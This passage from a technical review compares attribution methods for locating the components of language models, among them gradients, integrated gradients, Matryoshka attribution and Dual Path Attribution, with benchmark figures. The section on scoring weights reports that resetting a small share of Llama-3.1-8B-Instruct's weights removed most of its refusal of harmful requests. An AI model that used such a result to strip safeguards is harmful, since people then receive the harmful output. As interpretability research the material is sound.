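The models had four layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP block, for 20 components in all. They learned to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers and were then tested on sequences of eight to eleven. Ye ranked the components by gradient size and, separately, by how much accuracy dropped when each component's output was replaced with its average.

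The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 over nine training runs for reversal, but only 0.27 over ten runs for sorting, where individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. In the sorting models, the gradient tended to overrate heads in the second layer and underrate heads in the last, partly because gradients were about three times as large in the second layer. Ranking components within each layer might therefore work better than ranking them across the whole model.

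Some of the overrated components in the sorting models turned out to be redundant. Ye describes the joint drop of 43.8 percentage points, mentioned earlier, as 14 times the damage that single removals predict, but gets that ratio by dividing by 3.1, the average drop for one component. The sum of the separate drops is a fairer prediction. For two components, that sum is 6.2 points, which would make the ratio about 7.

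This result also weakens the claim that the gradient ranked the components wrongly. When Ye removed a pair of overrated components from the sorting models, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for an underrated pair. By that test, high gradients were a better guide than single ablations. The opposite happened on reversal, where accuracy fell by 10.1 points for the overrated pair and 36.4 for the underrated pair.

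It is unclear how far these findings apply to large language models. The problem need not be worse in larger models, because one head out of 1,024 usually has a smaller effect than one out of 16, and gradients estimate small effects better. Ye argues that it should be worse, since simple tasks should be the easiest case for gradients. In the Pythia results, however, attribution patching, which takes activations into account, found most of the important components in models with billions of parameters. Ye's results are still a good reason for not using gradient size alone, and for removing suspected duplicates together before calling them unimportant.

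### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka attribution* addresses redundancy by training the scores on many different sets of components. It gives each component a score $s_n$, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Turn each score into a mask value between 0 and 1, $\alpha_n = \sigma(s_n + c)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is the constant that makes the mask values add up to $k$.
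3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a mixture, $\alpha_n$ times its own output plus $1 - \alpha_n$ times its value from the other prompt.
4. Run a backward pass and adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

If four components have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k = 2$, then $c = -0.5$ and the mask values are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. A larger $k$ raises all four values but keeps their order. The final scores therefore give one ranking that works for sets of any size, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones.

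The method is closely related to IG. All scores are equal at the start, so every component has the same mask value $t$, which varies with $k$ from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The paper proves that after one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores are proportional to a version of IG that weights each point on the path by $6t(1-t)$, minus the average over all components. Later steps differ because some components are already mostly replaced. If two heads do the same job and the mask has largely replaced one of them, the gradient for the other is no longer close to zero. The learning accounts for most of the gain over IG. The method averaged 1.33 on the benchmark's validation examples without it and 2.06 with it.

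The paper also compares the methods with equal numbers of backward passes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B. These are the averages, calculated from its results for individual tasks:

| Method | Heads and MLP blocks, 2,000 passes | Single neurons, 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Gradient×input | 0.79 | 1.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.21 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.12 | 1.63 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.00 | 6.22 |

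The averages for heads and MLP blocks weight four kinds of task equally, while those for neurons cover only grammar and arithmetic. The methods don't benefit equally from the same number of passes, because extra passes keep improving the learned scores but only let gradient×input average over more examples.

Matryoshka attribution also benefits from training on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Its lead is much smaller on a second metric, which checks whether the remaining components still favor the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. On the validation examples, it averaged 0.48, compared with 0.47 for ten-step IG, 0.43 for AttnLRP and 0.15 for gradient×input. Most of its advantage on the main metric therefore comes from larger sets, where leaving out components that work against the answer can push the result far above 1. IG is nearly as good for finding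 the smallest set of components that still gives the right answer.

Exact activation patching did worse than IG on the main metric, even though it used 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task. On the test examples, Matryoshka attribution beat exact patching by 0.92 on average and ten-step IG by 0.77. Patching measures the effect of changing one component while all the others stay intact, so it is a poor guide to how well components work as a group.

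Training needs hundreds of prompt pairs and gives each component one score for all of them, so the learned scores describe a task rather than a single prompt. Anyone using the method to explain one surprising answer must first collect similar cases.

### Dual Path Attribution

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores every component using a single prompt, with no second prompt for comparison. The method is also called DPA, after the title of the paper's ICML 2026 version, *Dual Path Attribution*. It takes one forward and one backward pass, however many components there are.

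DPA starts with the target token's row of the output matrix, which is the direction in the final hidden state that raises the token's logit. It carries this vector back through the layers and adjusts it for how each layer would transform a hidden state. The adjusted vector at a given layer is called the effective target. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the effective target at the point where that output enters the hidden state.

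Suppose the target's row is (1, 0), and a head in an early layer writes (2, −1). Its direct contribution to the logit is 2. If the effective target at that layer is (1.5, 0.5), the head's score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the later layers add another 0.5.

DPA is named for two paths, content and control. The content path runs through the value vectors in attention and through one of the two signals that a Llama-style MLP block multiplies. The control path runs through the queries, keys and gates, which determine how much content gets through. DPA holds the normalization factors constant, replaces the gate and softmax with linear approximations, and by default gives each path half the credit.

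DPA's rules are very close to AttnLRP's. Both methods divide credit in attention the same way, and DPA takes its softmax rule from AttnLRP. Jantsch and colleagues didn't compare DPA with AttnLRP or GIM, so their results don't show whether it improves on either.

They tested the component scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing the highest-scored heads and neurons, then by keeping only those. The table gives the probability remaining in the second test minus the probability remaining in the first. Both are percentages of the original probability, averaged over tests that removed or kept different numbers of components.

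| Ranking | Factual sentences (Known 1000) | Choosing the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Heads by size of activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| DPA | 123.5 | 86.9 |

DPA was clearly best on factual sentences. On the name task, it was only slightly better than attribution patching and worse than ranking heads by activation size, which ignores the predicted word. Since such a simple ranking did so well, the name task is a weak test of whether a method has found the components behind a specific prediction.

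For the 1,024 heads on the name task, scores from DPA and activation patching had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. DPA was also much faster on long prompts, taking 129 seconds on SQuAD compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

In tests on factual sentences, component scores were most faithful with about 20 percent of the credit on content, while token scores were most faithful with 50 to 70 percent, so the default split between content and control isn't the best one for components. DPA also ignores interactions between components. Its target is a single logit, so it misses components that help the right answer by lowering the logits of competing answers. Using a logit difference as the target would include the components that lower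 the chosen competitor's logit.

### Scoring weights

Changing a weight by a small amount $\Delta w$ changes the target by about $\Delta w \cdot \partial f / \partial w$, so a gradient can score weights the same way it scores activations. One use is to find which fine-tuning changes caused a new behaviour. *Matryoshka attribution* tests this by looking for the weights that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. It scores rows of the weight matrices, then resets the top-scoring 1 percent to their values before instruction training.

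With learned scores, the model's result on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its instruction-following score fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. With scores from a randomly sampled version of IG, compliance rose to 59.5 and instruction-following fell to 47.5. The gradient scores identified weights that affected refusal, but were worse than the learned scores at separating them from weights the model needed for other abilities.

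A second use is to choose which weights to train. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* tests whether gradient scores can limit forgetting when a model learns several tasks in a row. It uses LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor. LoRA normally starts with $B = 0$, so the gradient for $A$ starts at zero. Selecting weights by their initial gradient scores therefore always picks them from $B$, while random selection would pick from both matrices. To make the comparison fair, the study drew both selections from $B$, each with 1.65 million weights, or 10 percent of the matrix.

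Qwen2.5-3B then learned five tasks in order: code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing. The study measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on the first four tasks from when the model learned each one to the end of training. Forgetting was 0.449 with the gradient selection and 0.294 with the random one, and the random selection did better in all seven runs. It also did better in all four runs of a smaller test on Phi-2.

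In every run, the gradient selection gave a lower loss on each task immediately after training on it, so the greater forgetting doesn't mean that the gradient picked unimportant weights. Small changes to weights with large gradients affect the loss most, so training them may help the model learn a new task quickly and also overwrite more of what it learned on earlier tasks. At the end of training, the average loss on the earlier tasks was only 0.08 higher with the gradient selection, a smaller gap than the difference in forgetting.

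The conclusion is also limited because the medical task accounted for 80 percent of the difference in forgetting and the main experiments used only one order of tasks. Accuracy showed no clear difference on the two tasks where the study could measure it reliably. The gradient selection retained 0.94 percentage points more accuracy on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of -2.91 to 4.80 points. The results apply to a selection fixed before training and provide little evidence about how well gradient scores explain a model's output.

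The paper also measured time and memory for scoring all 3.1 billion weights of the original model, which none of its forgetting experiments did. Gradient scoring took 585 seconds and 13.8 GB of memory, compared with 12 seconds and 7.4 GB for a score that needs only forward passes. About 6.2 GB of the 13.8 GB held the model, and another 6.2 GB held one gradient per weight. In the forgetting experiments, gradient scoring added only about 0.7 GB to the memory for the model. Skipping it saves a pass over 64 examples but doesn't reduce the peak memory of training, which runs backward passes anyway.

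The forward-only score, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. The study didn't test whether Wanda limits forgetting. In a sample of two million LoRA weights, its ranking correlated at only 0.09 with the gradient ranking, so it can't be used to estimate the gradient scores with less compute.
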